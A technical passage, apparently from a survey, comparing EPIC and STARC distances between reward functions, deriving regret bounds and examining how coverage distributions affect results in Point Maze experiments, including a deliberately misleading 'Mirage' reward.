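The error can be even larger. Skalse and Abate point out that S′-redistribution alone can turn any reward into two rewards whose EPIC distance is as close to 1 as desired. In this example, one reward could give 1,000 for failure and −249 for success, and the other −1,000 and 251. Each reward still averages 0.8, but the EPIC distance between them is above 0.999.

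EPIC can also assign a nonzero distance to rewards that are interchangeable in every environment. In the earlier example, one reward gives a single action 1 for remaining in a state and 0.5 for leaving it, and the other swaps these values. With two states, two actions, γ = 0.5 and uniform distributions, their EPIC distance is 0.40, while their distance under any STARC metric is 0.

A STARC distance is valid only for the transition probabilities used to compute it. Skalse and Abate illustrate this on a grid where the agent can slip, so that an attempt to move right ends up to the right, upper right or lower right with equal probability. One reward might give 1 for all three outcomes, and another −1 for a straight move and 2 for either diagonal, so both average 1. If the signs are reversed for moves to the left, the two rewards are equivalent on the slippery grid and their STARC distance is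 zero. If the agent stops slipping, only straight moves remain, so the two rewards rank policies in opposite order and the distance is as large as it can be.

Skalse and colleagues do not consider this dependence a serious limitation, because you can use the transition probabilities of the environment the agent will act in. You don't need to know them explicitly, since you can estimate VAL from samples. For cases where the environment is unknown, they also describe a class of "EPIC-like" metrics that follow the same three steps but remove only shaping. These metrics don't depend on the environment, but they have weaker guarantees.

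### A test of 222 combinations

Skalse and colleagues tested how much the choice of canonicalization, norm and metric matters in practice. They compared 222 combinations of the three, along with regret itself, in small random environments. Each environment had 32 states and 4 actions, with γ = 0.95, and an action could lead to about five of the 32 states on average.

The rewards were random numbers, drawn separately for every triple (s, a, s′). The researchers then rescaled, shifted or shaped some of them at random and made others sparse. Two rewards generated this way are almost always unrelated, so they moved from the first reward to the second in 16 equal steps and compared the first with the reward at each step. With 192 environments and 16 starting pairs in each, this gave 49,152 comparisons.

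*STARC: A General Framework for Quantifying Differences Between Reward Functions* tests how closely each distance correlates with regret. For each pair of rewards, it finds the best policy for each reward, measures that policy's normalized regret under the other reward, and averages the two figures. It tests the L1, L2 and L∞ norms, along with versions that weight each transition by its probability. It also tests VALPotential, which is VAL without the average over next states, and MinimalPotential, which maps a reward to the smallest version that shaping alone can reach. Both remove shaping but not S′-redistribution.

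| Canonicalization | L2 for both steps | L1 for both steps | Best pair of norms | Worst pair of norms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.618 | 0.597 | 0.633 | −0.048 |
| EPIC | 0.778 | 0.814 | 0.830 | 0.052 |
| DARD | 0.782 | 0.824 | 0.861 | 0.095 |
| MinimalPotential | 0.778 | 0.815 | 0.815 | 0.489 |
| VALPotential | 0.782 | 0.800 | 0.876 | −0.044 |
| VAL | 0.856 | 0.873 | 0.873 | 0.707 |

The last two columns cover only combinations that include the second step. Without it, every canonicalization performs much worse. For example, VAL with the L2 distance drops from 0.856 to 0.146, because the random scale of the rewards then dominates the result.

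VAL is the only canonicalization here that removes both shaping and S′-redistribution, so only VAL gives STARC metrics. It beats EPIC's canonicalization in 40 of the 42 combinations of norm and metric. Its bigger advantage may be that it is hard to misuse. The correlation for EPIC's canonicalization falls to 0.052 when the norm in the second step is L∞ weighted by probability and the distance is plain L∞. This is probably because the weighted norm measures a reward's size on possible transitions, while the plain distance takes the largest difference over all transitions, most of which are impossible. VAL gives every next state of an action the same value, so weighting L1 or L2 by the transition probabilities only multiplies the norm by a constant. The weighted and plain versions of these norms therefore have identical correlations in the VAL results.

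VALPotential, which is not a STARC canonicalization, has the highest correlation, 0.876, with L1 in the second step and weighted L1 as the distance. Skalse and colleagues suggest that weighting by probability has a similar effect to removing S′-redistribution, since it discards impossible transitions and gives unlikely ones less weight. The other results fit this explanation. With L2 for both steps, VAL leads EPIC's canonicalization by 0.078, but weighting the norms raises EPIC's figure from 0.778 to 0.823, which closes more than half of the gap. Someone who already has code for EPIC and knows the transition probabilities could get much of the benefit by changing the weights. Weighting only one of the two steps would still be risky, because VALPotential's correlation drops from 0.867 with weighted L1 in both steps to −0.035 if the distance is changed to plain L1.

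The best VAL combinations score too closely to choose between them. Using L1 for both steps gives 0.873, and using L1 followed by L2 gives 0.870. Using L2 for both steps gives a lower 0.856, but L1's lead there might not carry over to other kinds of rewards. Skalse and colleagues call their evidence on which STARC metric works best indicative rather than conclusive.

The test probably favors VAL. The rewards varied at random with the next state, and most actions had several possible outcomes, so there was a lot of S′-redistribution to remove. A hand-written reward for a robot usually changes smoothly from one state to the next, and the robot's actions have nearly certain outcomes, so the gap between VAL and EPIC could be smaller there. VAL also used the exact transition probabilities, which a user would often have to estimate. Skalse and colleagues ran one test in a continuous environment,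 the Reacher arm, but it compared only a handful of hand-written rewards.

The measure of regret was narrow too. It covered only optimal policies, whereas training often stops short of the optimum. It also averaged the loss under the true reward from optimizing the learned reward with the loss in the reverse direction. Someone who trains an agent on a learned reward cares only about the first loss, and a distance could track the average well but that loss less reliably.

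## Working out what a small distance guarantees about policy loss

The correlations that Skalse and colleagues measured describe what happens on average in randomly generated environments. An engineer can't use them to work out how much return an agent could lose in a particular environment if the learned reward is, say, 0.05 away from the true one. That requires a regret bound, which limits the loss in the worst case.

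### The bound for EPIC

Suppose an agent acts optimally for R₂ when the true reward is R₁. Gleave and colleagues prove that in an environment with finitely many states and actions, its regret under R₁ is at most

16 K ‖R₁‖₂ D / (1 − γ),

where D is the EPIC distance. The norm ‖R₁‖₂ is the root mean square of the reward over the coverage distribution, not the square root of a plain sum.

K must be large enough that, at every time step, the probability that either optimal policy makes a given transition is at most K times that transition's probability under the coverage distribution. If either policy can make a transition that has zero probability under the coverage distribution, no K is large enough and the theorem gives no guarantee.

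In the two-state example, let A be the true reward and C the learned one, with γ = 0.5, state 0 as the starting state and equal coverage of the four possible transitions. The optimal policies are deterministic, so some transitions have probability 1 at some step but a coverage probability of 1/4, which makes K = 4. The norm of A is √0.5 ≈ 0.707, and D is also 0.707. The bound is therefore 16 × 4 × 0.707 × 0.707 × 2 = 64.

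The actual regret is 2, the highest possible, because every policy's return under A is between 0 and 2. The bound falls below 2 only when D is less than about 0.022, which requires a correlation above 0.999 between the canonical rewards. The factor grows quickly in larger environments. With 32 states, 4 actions and γ = 0.95, K can be as high as 32 × 32 × 4 = 4,096 under uniform coverage, which makes the bound about 1.3 million times ‖R₁‖₂D.

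Numbers like these are useless for predicting regret. The theorem is more useful for showing that, for a given true reward and a given K, regret shrinks to zero as D does, whatever the transition probabilities are.

### Where the slack comes from

The proof first standardizes both rewards by canonicalizing each one and dividing it by its norm. It then bounds the regret in three steps. The table shows these steps for A and C, with each bound converted to the units of A.

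| Step | Bound on regret |
|---|---|
| Bound regret by the average absolute difference between the standardized rewards | 8 |
| Replace the average absolute difference with the root mean square, which equals 2D | 11.3 |
| Replace the norm of the canonical reward with 4 times the norm of the original | 64 |

The bound in the first row starts with a single policy. Its returns under the two standardized rewards differ by at most the discounted sum of the absolute differences between those rewards on the transitions it makes. Each transition occurs at most K times as often under the policy as under the coverage distribution, so this sum is at most K/(1 − γ) times the average absolute difference over the coverage distribution, a limit we call u.

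Regret is at most 2u. The learned reward might undervalue the truly best policy by u and overvalue another by u, and so rank that other policy higher even though it is 2u worse.

The largest loss of precision comes in the last row. A canonical reward is a sum of four terms, each with a norm no larger than the original reward's, so the proof bounds the canonical norm by 4 × 0.707 = 2.83. The canonical version of A has a norm of only 0.5. Anyone who has computed an EPIC distance already has this norm and can stop one step earlier, with the bound 4KσD/(1 − γ), where σ is the standard deviation of the canonical true reward over the coverage distribution.

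Stopping before the last step is also safer, because that step needs the coverage distribution to match the distributions used for canonicalization. Gleave and colleagues recommend leaving impossible transitions out of the coverage distribution to lower K, which can break this match. Suppose we add 1,000 to both A and −A on the impossible transition (0, stay, 1). With equal coverage of the four possible transitions, the EPIC distance between the results is 0.0032, since the extra 1,000 dominates both canonical rewards. The norm is still 0.707, because the extra reward is not covered. The published formula gives a bound of 0.29, but the regret is 2. The version with σ gives 14.3, a loose but valid bound. Skalse and colleagues warn in a footnote that using different distributions for the two stages breaks some of the results about EPIC.

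### Low error on the training data

When K is large, a learned reward can fit its training data closely and still produce a bad policy. If e is the average absolute error over the data, the argument behind the first row of the table limits regret to 2Ke/(1 − γ), which can be large even when e is small.

Suppose that 97% of the data in the two-state environment are transitions from state 0 to itself, and each of the other three transitions makes up 1%. A learned reward matches A everywhere except on 0→1, where it gives −1.1 instead of 1, so its average error is 0.021. Under the learned reward, moving to state 1 and staying there is worth −1.1 + 1 = −0.1, so the agent stays in state 0 and loses the entire achievable return of 2. If 0→1 made up 0.01% of the data, the average error would be 0.00021 and the regret would still be 2. So for any error threshold above zero, there is a dataset on which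 a learned reward can fall below the threshold and still lead to the maximum regret. But if the dataset is fixed and covers every transition, a low enough error guarantees low regret.

Training a language model on a learned reward can make K very large. The usual method penalizes moving away from the original model, with weight β. As *How Neural Reward Models Learn Features for Policy Optimization* (2026) explains, the best policy under this penalty multiplies the original probability of each answer by a factor proportional to exp(r/β), where r is the answer's learned reward. If most answers have a reward near 0 and β is 0.25, a rare answer with a reward of 2 becomes about 3,000 times as likely. Answers whose reward the model overestimates get the largest increases, so the errors that matter most may be on answers that hardly appear in the training data.

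One remedy is to keep the data close to what the policy does. *Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* describes a method that retrains the reward model during policy training and gives more weight to examples the current policy is more likely to produce. Retraining only once every few updates was enough to improve significantly on the baselines in summarization and chatbot tasks. The method requires the original policy's probability for every training example, which is not always available.

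Better coverage can't correct labels that measure the wrong thing. *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (2025) studies labels that confuse a state's reward with its long-term value. In one version of its example, states 1, 2 and 3 give rewards of 0, −1 and 10. An attempt to move from state 1 to state 2 succeeds one time in ten, state 2 leads to state 3, and state 3 leads back to state 1. The best policy keeps cycling through the three states and earns an average of 0.75 per step.

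The reward that fits the labels best is the optimal value function plus a constant. If the constant is set so that state 1 gets 0, state 2 gets 7.5 and state 3 gets 9.25. State 2 scores highly because it leads to state 3. But an agent trained on this reward stays in state 2 and collects 7.5 at every step, because moving on would mean a long wait in state 1. Its true reward is −1 per step, the worst possible. The theorem holds even when the data connect all the states, and more data would not help. With uniform distributions, the EPIC distance between the learned and true rewards is 0.46, so comparing the two rewards directly would reveal an error that the training loss does not.

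### Continuous environments

With continuous states, the transitions that an optimal policy makes may have zero probability under the coverage distribution. The rewards on those transitions could then change by any amount, and regret with them, while the EPIC distance stayed the same. Gleave and colleagues rule this out by assuming that rewards are Lipschitz, which means that moving from one transition to another changes the reward by at most L times the distance between them. The bound becomes

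16 ‖R₁‖₂ [αD/(1 − γ) + L(B₀ + γB₁ + γ²B₂ + …)].

Here α replaces K, and Bₜ is the average distance that probability has to move to turn the coverage distribution into the policy's distribution of transitions at step t, when each part of the coverage can supply up to α times its own probability. The user can choose any α of at least 1. For example, suppose coverage is uniform between 0 and 1 and a policy's transitions are uniform between 0.5 and 0.6. With α = 10, the coverage in that interval can supply all the probability needed, so the distance is 0. With α = 1, all of the coverage has to move into the interval, and the average distance is about 0.23.

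The theorem defines L as the Lipschitz constant of the original rewards, but it has to be the constant of the standardized rewards, which is how the proof uses it. Otherwise, multiplying both rewards by 0.1 would divide the regret by 10 and the second term of the bound by 100, and a small enough multiplier would make the bound false.

The second term does not depend on D, but a further theorem shows that regret is still zero when D is zero, provided that the coverage density is above some positive minimum everywhere and the space of transitions is bounded. If two Lipschitz rewards differ noticeably at one point, they also differ throughout a small region around it. The coverage distribution gives that region some weight, so the difference raises D.

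### What regret should be compared with

The norm in the EPIC bound depends on features of the reward that have no effect on the agent. B is A with potential shaping, so the two rank all policies the same way. But the norm of B is 2.55, about 3.6 times that of A, so using B as the true reward raises the bound from 64 to about 231, while the actual regret is still 2. The bound with σ avoids this problem because A and B have the same canonical reward.

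Skalse and colleagues make a broader objection. They measure regret relative to the gap between the best and worst achievable returns, and a reward's norm can be very large even when this gap is very small.

The pair made by adding 1,000 to both A and −A on the impossible transition has an EPIC distance of 0.0017, this time with uniform coverage of all eight triples (s, a, s′) to match the canonicalization. The two rewards rank all policies in opposite orders, so the best policy for one is the worst for the other and the normalized regret is 1, its maximum. The published bound holds, but it is about 154. If the extra reward were a million instead of a thousand, the distance would be a thousand times smaller and the norm a thousand times larger, so the bound would still be about 154.

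This is also how the general proof works. It takes two opposite rewards, scales both down, and adds the same large S′-redistribution to each. The addition doesn't change the value of any policy, but it makes the two rewards nearly identical under EPIC. A less artificial example is a solar-powered robot whose reward depends mostly on how sunny the next moment is. A learned reward could match the part that depends on sunshine, reverse the part that depends on the robot's actions, and still be close to the true reward under EPIC.

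The EPIC bound is still informative despite this objection. For a given true reward, the norm and the range of returns are both fixed, so regret still falls to zero with D. For A, dividing by the range gives a normalized regret of at most about 45D, but no single constant in place of 45 works for all true rewards. The norm also has the advantage of not changing with the environment. Skalse and colleagues themselves prove a more general version of the EPIC bound, in which regret is at most U‖R₁‖₂D and one constant U works for all transition probabilities and starting states. Their version also covers agents that do not act optimally, because it limits the loss from replacing any policy with another that R₂ ranks at least as high.

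### Sound and complete distances

The same idea of regret leads to two formal requirements. Write J₁(π) and J₂(π) for a policy's expected return under R₁ and R₂, and G₁ for the gap between the highest and lowest values of J₁. Skalse and colleagues call a distance d sound if there is a constant U such that, for all rewards R₁ and R₂ and all policies with J₂(π₂) ≥ J₂(π₁),

J₁(π₁) − J₁(π₂) ≤ U · G₁ · d(R₁, R₂).

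They call d complete if there is a positive constant L such that, for all R₁ and R₂, some pair of policies with J₂(π₂) ≥ J₂(π₁) satisfies

J₁(π₁) − J₁(π₂) ≥ L · G₁ · d(R₁, R₂).

A complete distance must also be zero between two rewards if all policies are equally good under each of them. (This L has nothing to do with the Lipschitz constant.)

A small distance guarantees low regret if d is sound. If d is complete, a large distance means that high regret is possible, so a distant reward is never rejected over a harmless difference.

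The definitions allow any pair of policies because training may stop at any point. Suppose C is the true reward, A is the learned one, and the agent begins by staying put in both states. Training on A might first lead it to switch in both states. That raises its return under A from 0 to 4/3 and lowers its return under C from 2 to 0, which is the full range of returns under C. If training continues to the best policy for A, the return under C recovers to 1. The fully trained agent's normalized regret is only 0.5, but it reaches 1 during training.

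All STARC metrics are sound and complete. EPIC is neither, as the examples with impossible transitions and S′-redistribution show. DARD was introduced without a regret bound. Nyanhongo and colleagues prove one for SRRD that, like EPIC's, is in terms of the norm.

### Policies as points and rewards as directions

STARC metrics have both properties for a geometric reason. A policy's occupancy measure lists, for each transition (s, a, s′), the expected discounted number of times the policy makes that transition. The policy's expected return is the sum of these numbers, each multiplied by the reward for its transition. We can therefore treat a policy as a point and a reward function as a direction, with the return measuring how far the point lies in that direction.

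For the two-state example, a plane is enough. The coordinates below count each action with its discount, starting from state 0.

| Policy | Switches minus stays in state 0 | Stays minus switches in state 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Switch in 0, stay in 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Switch in both | 4/3 | −2/3 |
| Stay in 0, either action in 1 | −2 | 0 |

Randomized policies fill in the triangle between these three points. Under value-adjusted leveling (VAL), the canonical version of A is the direction (0.5, 0.5) and that of C is (−0.5, 0.5), which are at a right angle. The dot products of the three points with A's direction are 1, 1/3 and −1, which are the returns 2, 4/3 and 0 minus 1.

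In general, the policies form a polytope of dimension |S|(|A| − 1), a solid with flat faces. Shaping and S′-redistribution change a reward only in directions perpendicular to this polytope, so they shift all returns equally or not at all. Once you project two rewards onto the directions in which policies differ, only the angle between them can make them rank policies differently.

To prove that STARC metrics are complete, Skalse and colleagues use the fact that the polytope contains a small ball. If the angle between the projected rewards is θ, two policies on opposite sides of the ball can have equal returns under R₂ while their returns under R₁ differ by the length of the projected R₁ times the ball's diameter times sin θ. If θ exceeds 90°, another pair of policies gives a larger difference. A larger angle therefore makes more regret possible, and the rest of the proof shows that the angle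 is at least a fixed multiple of the STARC distance.

The proof of soundness resembles that of the EPIC bound. If two standardized rewards are close, every policy has nearly the same return under both, so optimizing the learned reward loses at most twice the difference in return. The last step converts this loss back to the units of the original reward. The size of a canonical reward and its range of returns are both norms on the same finite-dimensional space, so their ratio is bounded. This step fails for EPIC, because its canonical rewards can be large even when their range of returns is zero.

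### Equivalent up to constants

Any two distances that are both sound and complete are within constant factors of each other. Let W be the worst-case normalized regret for a pair of rewards. If d₁ is complete and d₂ is sound, then L₁d₁ ≤ W ≤ U₂d₂ for some positive constants L₁ and U₂, so d₁ is at most U₂/L₁ times d₂. Swapping d₁ and d₂ gives the bound in the other direction.

Skalse and colleagues conclude that nobody should expect to improve significantly on STARC metrics. This holds for the kind of guarantee a metric gives, but constant factors can still matter a lot in practice, because they can change which of two learned rewards is closer to the true one. In their experiments, the correlation between regret and normalized VAL distances varied from 0.707 to 0.873 depending on the norms, although all of those distances are equivalent up to constant factors.

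The theorems do not give the sizes of the constants, but the triangle in the two-state example is simple enough to work them out. With VAL, L2 norms and state 0 as the starting state, the worst-case normalized regret is always between about 0.46 and 2.2 times the distance. A distance of 0.05 therefore guarantees a regret of at most about 11% of the range.

Suppose that an attempt to switch out of state 0 succeeds only one time in a hundred. The agent then spends almost all its time in state 0 whatever it does, and the triangle becomes very thin. The constants change to about 0.0075 and 134, so the same distance of 0.05 guarantees nothing about policy loss.

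This problem can actually occur, as a simple example shows. Let the true reward be 1 for staying in state 1, −1 for leaving it and 0 for anything in state 0. Let the learned reward be the same, except that it also gives 0.006 for staying in state 0 and −0.006 for trying to leave. The STARC distance between them is about 0.006. Under the learned reward, staying in state 0 forever has a return of 0.012, while trying to reach state 1 has a return of about 0.008, so the agent never tries. It loses about 0.02 in true return, which is two thirds of the achievable range.

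People could reasonably disagree about how serious this loss is. It is most of what the agent could affect, which is the quantity Skalse and colleagues want to measure, but it is tiny compared with the rewards of 1 and −1. Someone who cares about the absolute amount would prefer a bound like EPIC's. Its seriousness depends on whether the units of the true reward mean anything outside the environment, as they would if the reward were money or injuries avoided.

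The constants must come from the environment where the agent will act. The proofs also need finitely many states and actions, because the ratio between two norms can be unbounded in an infinite-dimensional space. You can still compute a STARC distance for a robot with continuous joint angles, but these theorems don't bound its regret. EPIC has the Lipschitz bound for such cases.

### Can a distance give a lower bound on regret?

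Gleave and colleagues point out that no distance can give a lower bound on regret in every environment. Their example is an environment that moves to a random state whatever the agent does, so all policies have the same return and regret is always zero. This requires rewards that don't depend on the action, like A and C, since otherwise some actions would give more reward than others. The EPIC distance between A and C is still 0.707 in such an environment, even though all policies are equally good under both rewards.

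STARC metrics do not contradict this, because a STARC distance depends on the environment. When the next state is random, the canonical versions of A and C are both zero, and so is the STARC distance between them. It is therefore a little unfair to criticize EPIC for being incomplete in a single environment, since it was designed to give the same distance in every environment.

Skalse and colleagues prove that two reward functions can have a positive EPIC distance even if optimizing one causes no regret under the other in any environment. Their counterexample is the earlier pair in which only one action in one state earns any reward, with a positive number ε in place of 0.5. R₁ gives 1 for remaining in the state and ε for moving to a second one, R₂ swaps these values, and the two rank all policies alike in every environment. This would fail with ε = 0, because an agent that always moved would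 earn nothing under R₁ and 1 under R₂. With two states, two actions, γ = 0.5 and uniform distributions, the EPIC distance approaches 0.80 as ε approaches zero.

The converse that Ng, Harada and Russell proved still holds, because it guarantees only that adding F = R₂ − R₁ changes the optimal policies for *some* reward in *some* environment, not necessarily for R₁. With ε = 0.5, F is −0.5 for the action of remaining and 0.5 for the action of moving. In an environment where both actions leave the agent where it is, a reward of 0.25 for remaining and 0 for moving makes remaining optimal. Adding F changes these rewards to −0.25 and 0.5, so moving becomes optimal.

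Pairs like R₁ and R₂ are probably rare among realistic rewards, because most rewards involve trade-offs between several states and actions, and changing the transition probabilities will usually expose a difference. When two rewards lead to the same behavior but have a large EPIC distance, S′-redistribution is a more likely reason. For example, the EPIC distance between A and its redistributed copy is 0.79. An engineer who finds a large EPIC distance and knows where the agent will be used should compute a STARC distance for that environment before rejecting the learned reward.

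## Choosing the transitions on which rewards are compared

The definition of EPIC leaves the choice of distributions to the user, so two people can correctly compute different distances between the same two rewards. In the two-state example, the distance between A and C can be anything from 0 to 1, depending on how much weight each state gets.

### Where the distributions enter

EPIC canonicalizes rewards using a state distribution and an action distribution, then computes their correlation over a coverage distribution. Wulfe and colleagues point out that canonicalization samples states and actions independently, while the state, action and next state of each transition are sampled jointly from the coverage distribution.

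Shaping cancels out no matter which state and action distributions you choose. These distributions only determine which shaped version of a reward represents all the others. The coverage distribution determines how much each transition counts in the comparison. If neither the state distribution nor the coverage distribution gives a state any weight, its rewards have no effect on the distance.

Users rarely choose the coverage distribution separately from the states and actions used for canonicalization. In most experiments, Gleave and colleagues record runs of a policy, use the transitions as coverage, and canonicalize with the states and actions from those transitions. Changing the policy therefore changes both the coverage and the canonicalization.

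### How far one wrong value can move the result

Suppose a learned reward is wrong by λ for taking action u in state x and arriving in x′. A random action and next state are u and x′ with probability P(u)P(x′), so m(x), the average reward for leaving x, is wrong by e = λP(u)P(x′). The averages for all other states are right. Canonicalization subtracts m(s), adds γm(s′) and subtracts γm̄, so the error in its adjustment depends on the transition:

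| Transition | Error in the adjustment |
|---|---|
| From x to another state | −e − γP(x)e |
| From another state to x | γe − γP(x)e |
| Between two other states | −γP(x)e |

The first row has the largest error, which gives the bound λ(1 + γP(x))P(u)P(x′) that Gleave and colleagues prove. The term γP(x)e is the same for every transition, so it doesn't affect the correlation. Only the errors of e on transitions leaving x and γe on transitions entering x can change the distance.

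These errors are proportional to the probability of the next state x′. For the copy of A with an extra 1,000 on the impossible transition (0, stay, 1), e is 250 if both states are equally likely, 450 if state 1 has a probability of 0.9, and 50 if it has a probability of 0.1. A state distribution taken from an expert that spends most of its time in a few states therefore magnifies the errors caused by wrong rewards for impossible jumps into those states.

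The bound applies only to the adjustment. If the coverage distribution includes the wrong transition, the full error λ also affects the correlation directly. If that transition has probability p under the coverage distribution, the error adds about pλ² to the variance of the canonical reward. An error ten times the correct reward's standard deviation, on 1% of the transitions, therefore roughly doubles the variance.

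### When the distributions do not match

Another result besides the published regret bound can fail when the coverage distribution does not match the distributions used for canonicalization. Skalse and colleagues show that EPIC equals half the L2 distance between normalized canonical rewards only if those rewards average zero over the coverage distribution. If the state, action and next state in coverage are drawn independently from the canonicalization distributions, R, m(s) and m(s′) all average m̄. The canonical reward then averages m̄ − m̄ + γm̄ − γm̄ = 0, but under other coverage distributions its average is usually not zero.

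For example, suppose an expert for reward A goes to state 1 and stays there, but picks the wrong action 2% of the time. In the long run, about 96% of its transitions are 1→1, 2% are 1→0 and 2% are 0→1, while 0→0 almost never occurs. If canonicalization uses uniform distributions, canonical A averages 0.48 over these transitions and canonical C averages 0.46. The Pearson distance between them is 0.39, but the L2 formula gives 0.14. Skalse and colleagues make the two formulas agree again by subtracting from each canonical reward its average over the coverage distribution.

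The mismatch does less harm with the Pearson distance. EPIC is still a pseudometric that ignores shaping and positive scaling, whatever the coverage. An exact match also has a drawback, because independent draws fill the coverage with impossible transitions. Gleave and colleagues include such coverage among the "pathological" choices they test.

### A blind spot in the two-state example

The canonical versions of A and C are equal on transitions out of state 1 and opposite on transitions out of state 0. Suppose a share p of the covered transitions leave state 1 and the rest leave state 0, with each group split evenly between the two next states. The correlation is then p − (1 − p) = 2p − 1, and the EPIC distance is √(1 − p).

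| Share of transitions out of state 1 | Distance from A to C |
|---|---|
| 0 | 1 |
| 0.5 | 0.707 |
| 0.9 | 0.316 |
| 0.99 | 0.1 |
| 1 | 0 |

If the data contain only transitions out of state 1, the distance is 0, even though an agent in state 0 should switch under A but stay under C.

STARC metrics have the same weakness if their norms are weighted by such data. Value-adjusted leveling with the uniform policy gives A and C the same canonical values as EPIC does, so the distance between A and C over transitions out of state 1 is also 0. The STARC theorems don't apply here, because a measure that leaves out every transition out of state 0 is not a norm on canonical rewards.

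The expert above makes 98% of its transitions from state 1, yet its coverage gives a distance of 0.39, not √0.02 = 0.14. Correlation measures departures from the average, and the expert's many identical 1→1 transitions contribute little to it. The distance depends mostly on the rare moves from 1 to 0 and back, and A and C agree on only one of these two moves. A large dataset from a good policy may therefore contain very little evidence about how two rewards differ.

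### Four learned rewards in a maze

Gleave and colleagues tested how much coverage matters in Point Maze, where an agent has to get around a wall to reach a goal. They compared the true reward with four learned ones:

- a regression model fitted to reward labels;
- a preference model fitted to comparisons between short pieces of runs;
- a state-only model from adversarial inverse reinforcement learning (AIRL), which trains a reward and a policy together from expert demonstrations;
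- an AIRL model that also sees the action.

The true reward supplied all the labels and comparisons, and an expert trained on it supplied the demonstrations.

Coverage came from a policy that acts at random, from an expert, or from a mixture that switches between the two with a probability of 5% at each step, so each lasts about 20 steps at a time. The researchers then trained new policies on each reward, both in the original maze and in one with the wall moved, where a policy from the original maze would run straight into it. These are the EPIC distances from the true reward and the true returns of the trained policies, averaged over nine training runs:

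| Reward | Random | Expert | Mixture | Return, original maze | Return, wall moved |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| True | 0.000 | 0.000 | 0.000 | −5.2 | −6.6 |
| Regression | 0.036 | 0.034 | 0.026 | −5.5 | −6.3 |
| Preference | 0.069 | 0.100 | 0.057 | −5.6 | −5.0 |
| AIRL, state-only | 0.572 | 0.520 | 0.404 | −27.3 | −22.7 |
| AIRL, state and action | 0.776 | 0.930 | 0.894 | −30.7 | −29.0 |

Across the three distributions, each learned reward's distance varies by less than a factor of two, and the order of the rewards stays the same. The distances also separate the two useful rewards from the two useless ones in both mazes, although they were computed only in the original one.

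They don't predict the order within the useful pair. With the wall moved, the preference model's policy did better than both the regression model's policy and the policy trained on the true reward. The 95% intervals don't overlap, so this is probably not chance. The preference reward may have been easier to learn from. With only four learned rewards in two widely separated groups, the experiment is a fairly easy test of prediction.

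The policies that AIRL trained alongside its rewards had returns of −5.4 and −5.1 in the original maze, close to the expert's. Gleave and colleagues suggest that the AIRL rewards are reasonable on the transitions these policies make, but not on those of a policy trained from scratch. The large distances under expert coverage fit this explanation poorly, because the expert's transitions should be similar to those of the AIRL policies. The distances may be large because EPIC's canonicalization still pairs states at random, and so evaluates the rewards on transitions that neither the expert nor the AIRL policies make.

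The two simpler measures, NPEC (the search for the nearest equivalent reward) and ERC (the correlation of episode returns), depend more on coverage. This table shows how many times farther from the true reward the state-only AIRL model is than the preference model:

| Method | Random | Expert | Mixture |
|---|---|---|---|
| EPIC | 8 | 5 | 7 |
| NPEC | 96 | 2 | 50 |
| ERC | 22 | 1.5 | 12 |

This comparison exaggerates EPIC's advantage over NPEC because NPEC uses squared errors. Squaring the EPIC distances gives ratios of about 69, 27 and 51, which still vary much less than NPEC's. Some of NPEC's variation comes from its search, which under expert coverage gave three of the four learned rewards distances above the theoretical maximum of 1. ERC ranked the four rewards in the same order under all three distributions, even though its ratios changed.

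### Mirage, a reward designed to escape detection

Gleave and colleagues also designed a reward, called Mirage, to make these methods fail. It equals the true reward almost everywhere, but gives more for being near a "mirage" state than for being at the goal. The mirage state is far from the agent's start, on the opposite side of the wall, so a random policy rarely reaches it and an expert is even less likely to.

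| Method | Random | Expert | Mixture |
|---|---|---|---|
| EPIC | 0.017 | 0.00005 | 0.397 |
| NPEC | 0.0007 | 0.006 | 0.597 |
| ERC | 0.035 | below 0.00001 | 0.166 |

Policies trained on Mirage had true returns of −30.4 in the original maze and −29.1 with the wall moved, about as bad as the worst AIRL model. But under random or expert coverage, Mirage's EPIC distance to the true reward is smaller than that of any learned reward. Under expert coverage, it equals the estimated distance from the true reward to itself. The problem shows up only under the mixture of the two policies, because the expert takes the agent around the wall and the random policy then makes it stray from the path to the goal.

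A few transitions can have this effect if the rewards differ greatly on them. Suppose one reward equals the original plus a bonus on a share p of the transitions, where the bonus is ten times the original's standard deviation and unrelated to the original. The correlation between the two rewards is then about 1/√(1 + 100p). If p is one in 100,000, the distance is about 0.016, close to Mirage's under random coverage. If p is 1%, the distance is about 0.38, close to Mirage's under the mixture.

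Rare transitions also make the estimate unstable. The 95% interval for Mirage under random coverage runs from 0.003 to 0.035, while the intervals for the learned rewards are within 1% of their estimates. Each estimate used 32,768 transitions, and a transition with a probability of one in 100,000 would be missing from most samples of that size.

The regret bound still holds for Mirage, but it is almost uninformative under random or expert coverage. An agent that optimizes Mirage makes transitions that the coverage hardly includes, so K, or its counterpart for continuous states, is very large.

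Gleave and colleagues note that any black-box test of a reward, including the rollout method, is informative only about the transitions it visits. Training a policy did expose the flaw in Mirage, though, because training steers the agent toward any high reward it can find. Sampling from a fixed coverage distribution isn't steered toward the transitions where a learned reward is too high.

Some studies still compare rewards only on transitions from good policies. *A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design* (2026) studies methods in which language models write reward functions for simulated robots and revise them after seeing the trained policies. To test whether revision brings these rewards closer to the benchmark's own reward, the paper computes EPIC distances on 1,024 transitions from a competent policy. The average distances were about 0.2 to 0.45, compared with 0.65 to 0.74 for random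 rewards, so EPIC did detect some similarity. But within a task, the distance had almost no relation to the benchmark score, with rank correlations of −0.08 on one set of tasks and +0.08 on the other.

Narrow coverage may be one reason the distance didn't predict the score. A policy in training spends much of its time in situations a competent policy never reaches, and these distances don't measure what the reward does there. The score also depends on how easy a reward is to learn from, which EPIC ignores, so better coverage might not have made the distance predictive. However, the paper's statement that two rewards at distance 0 have the same optimal policies is too strong for this coverage, for the same reason that A and C can have distance 0.

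### Deliberately bad coverage

Gleave and colleagues repeated the Point Maze comparison with four coverage distributions chosen to cause trouble:

- "shuffled" coverage draws states, actions and next states independently from a random policy's data;
- "noise" coverage draws every component of the states from a normal distribution and the actions from a uniform one;
- "jail" confines a random policy to a square 0.09 wide, with the goal 0.5 away;
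- "wrong corner" comes from a policy that heads for the corner opposite the goal.

| Reward | Shuffled | Noise | Jail | Wrong corner |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Regression | 0.128 | 0.398 | 0.705 | 0.206 |
| Preference | 0.147 | 0.433 | 0.463 | 0.349 |
| AIRL, state-only | 0.573 | 0.541 | 0.713 | 0.710 |
| AIRL, state and action | 0.771 | 0.628 | 0.558 | 0.669 |
| Mirage | 0.042 | 0.00006 | 0.00003 | 0.00005 |

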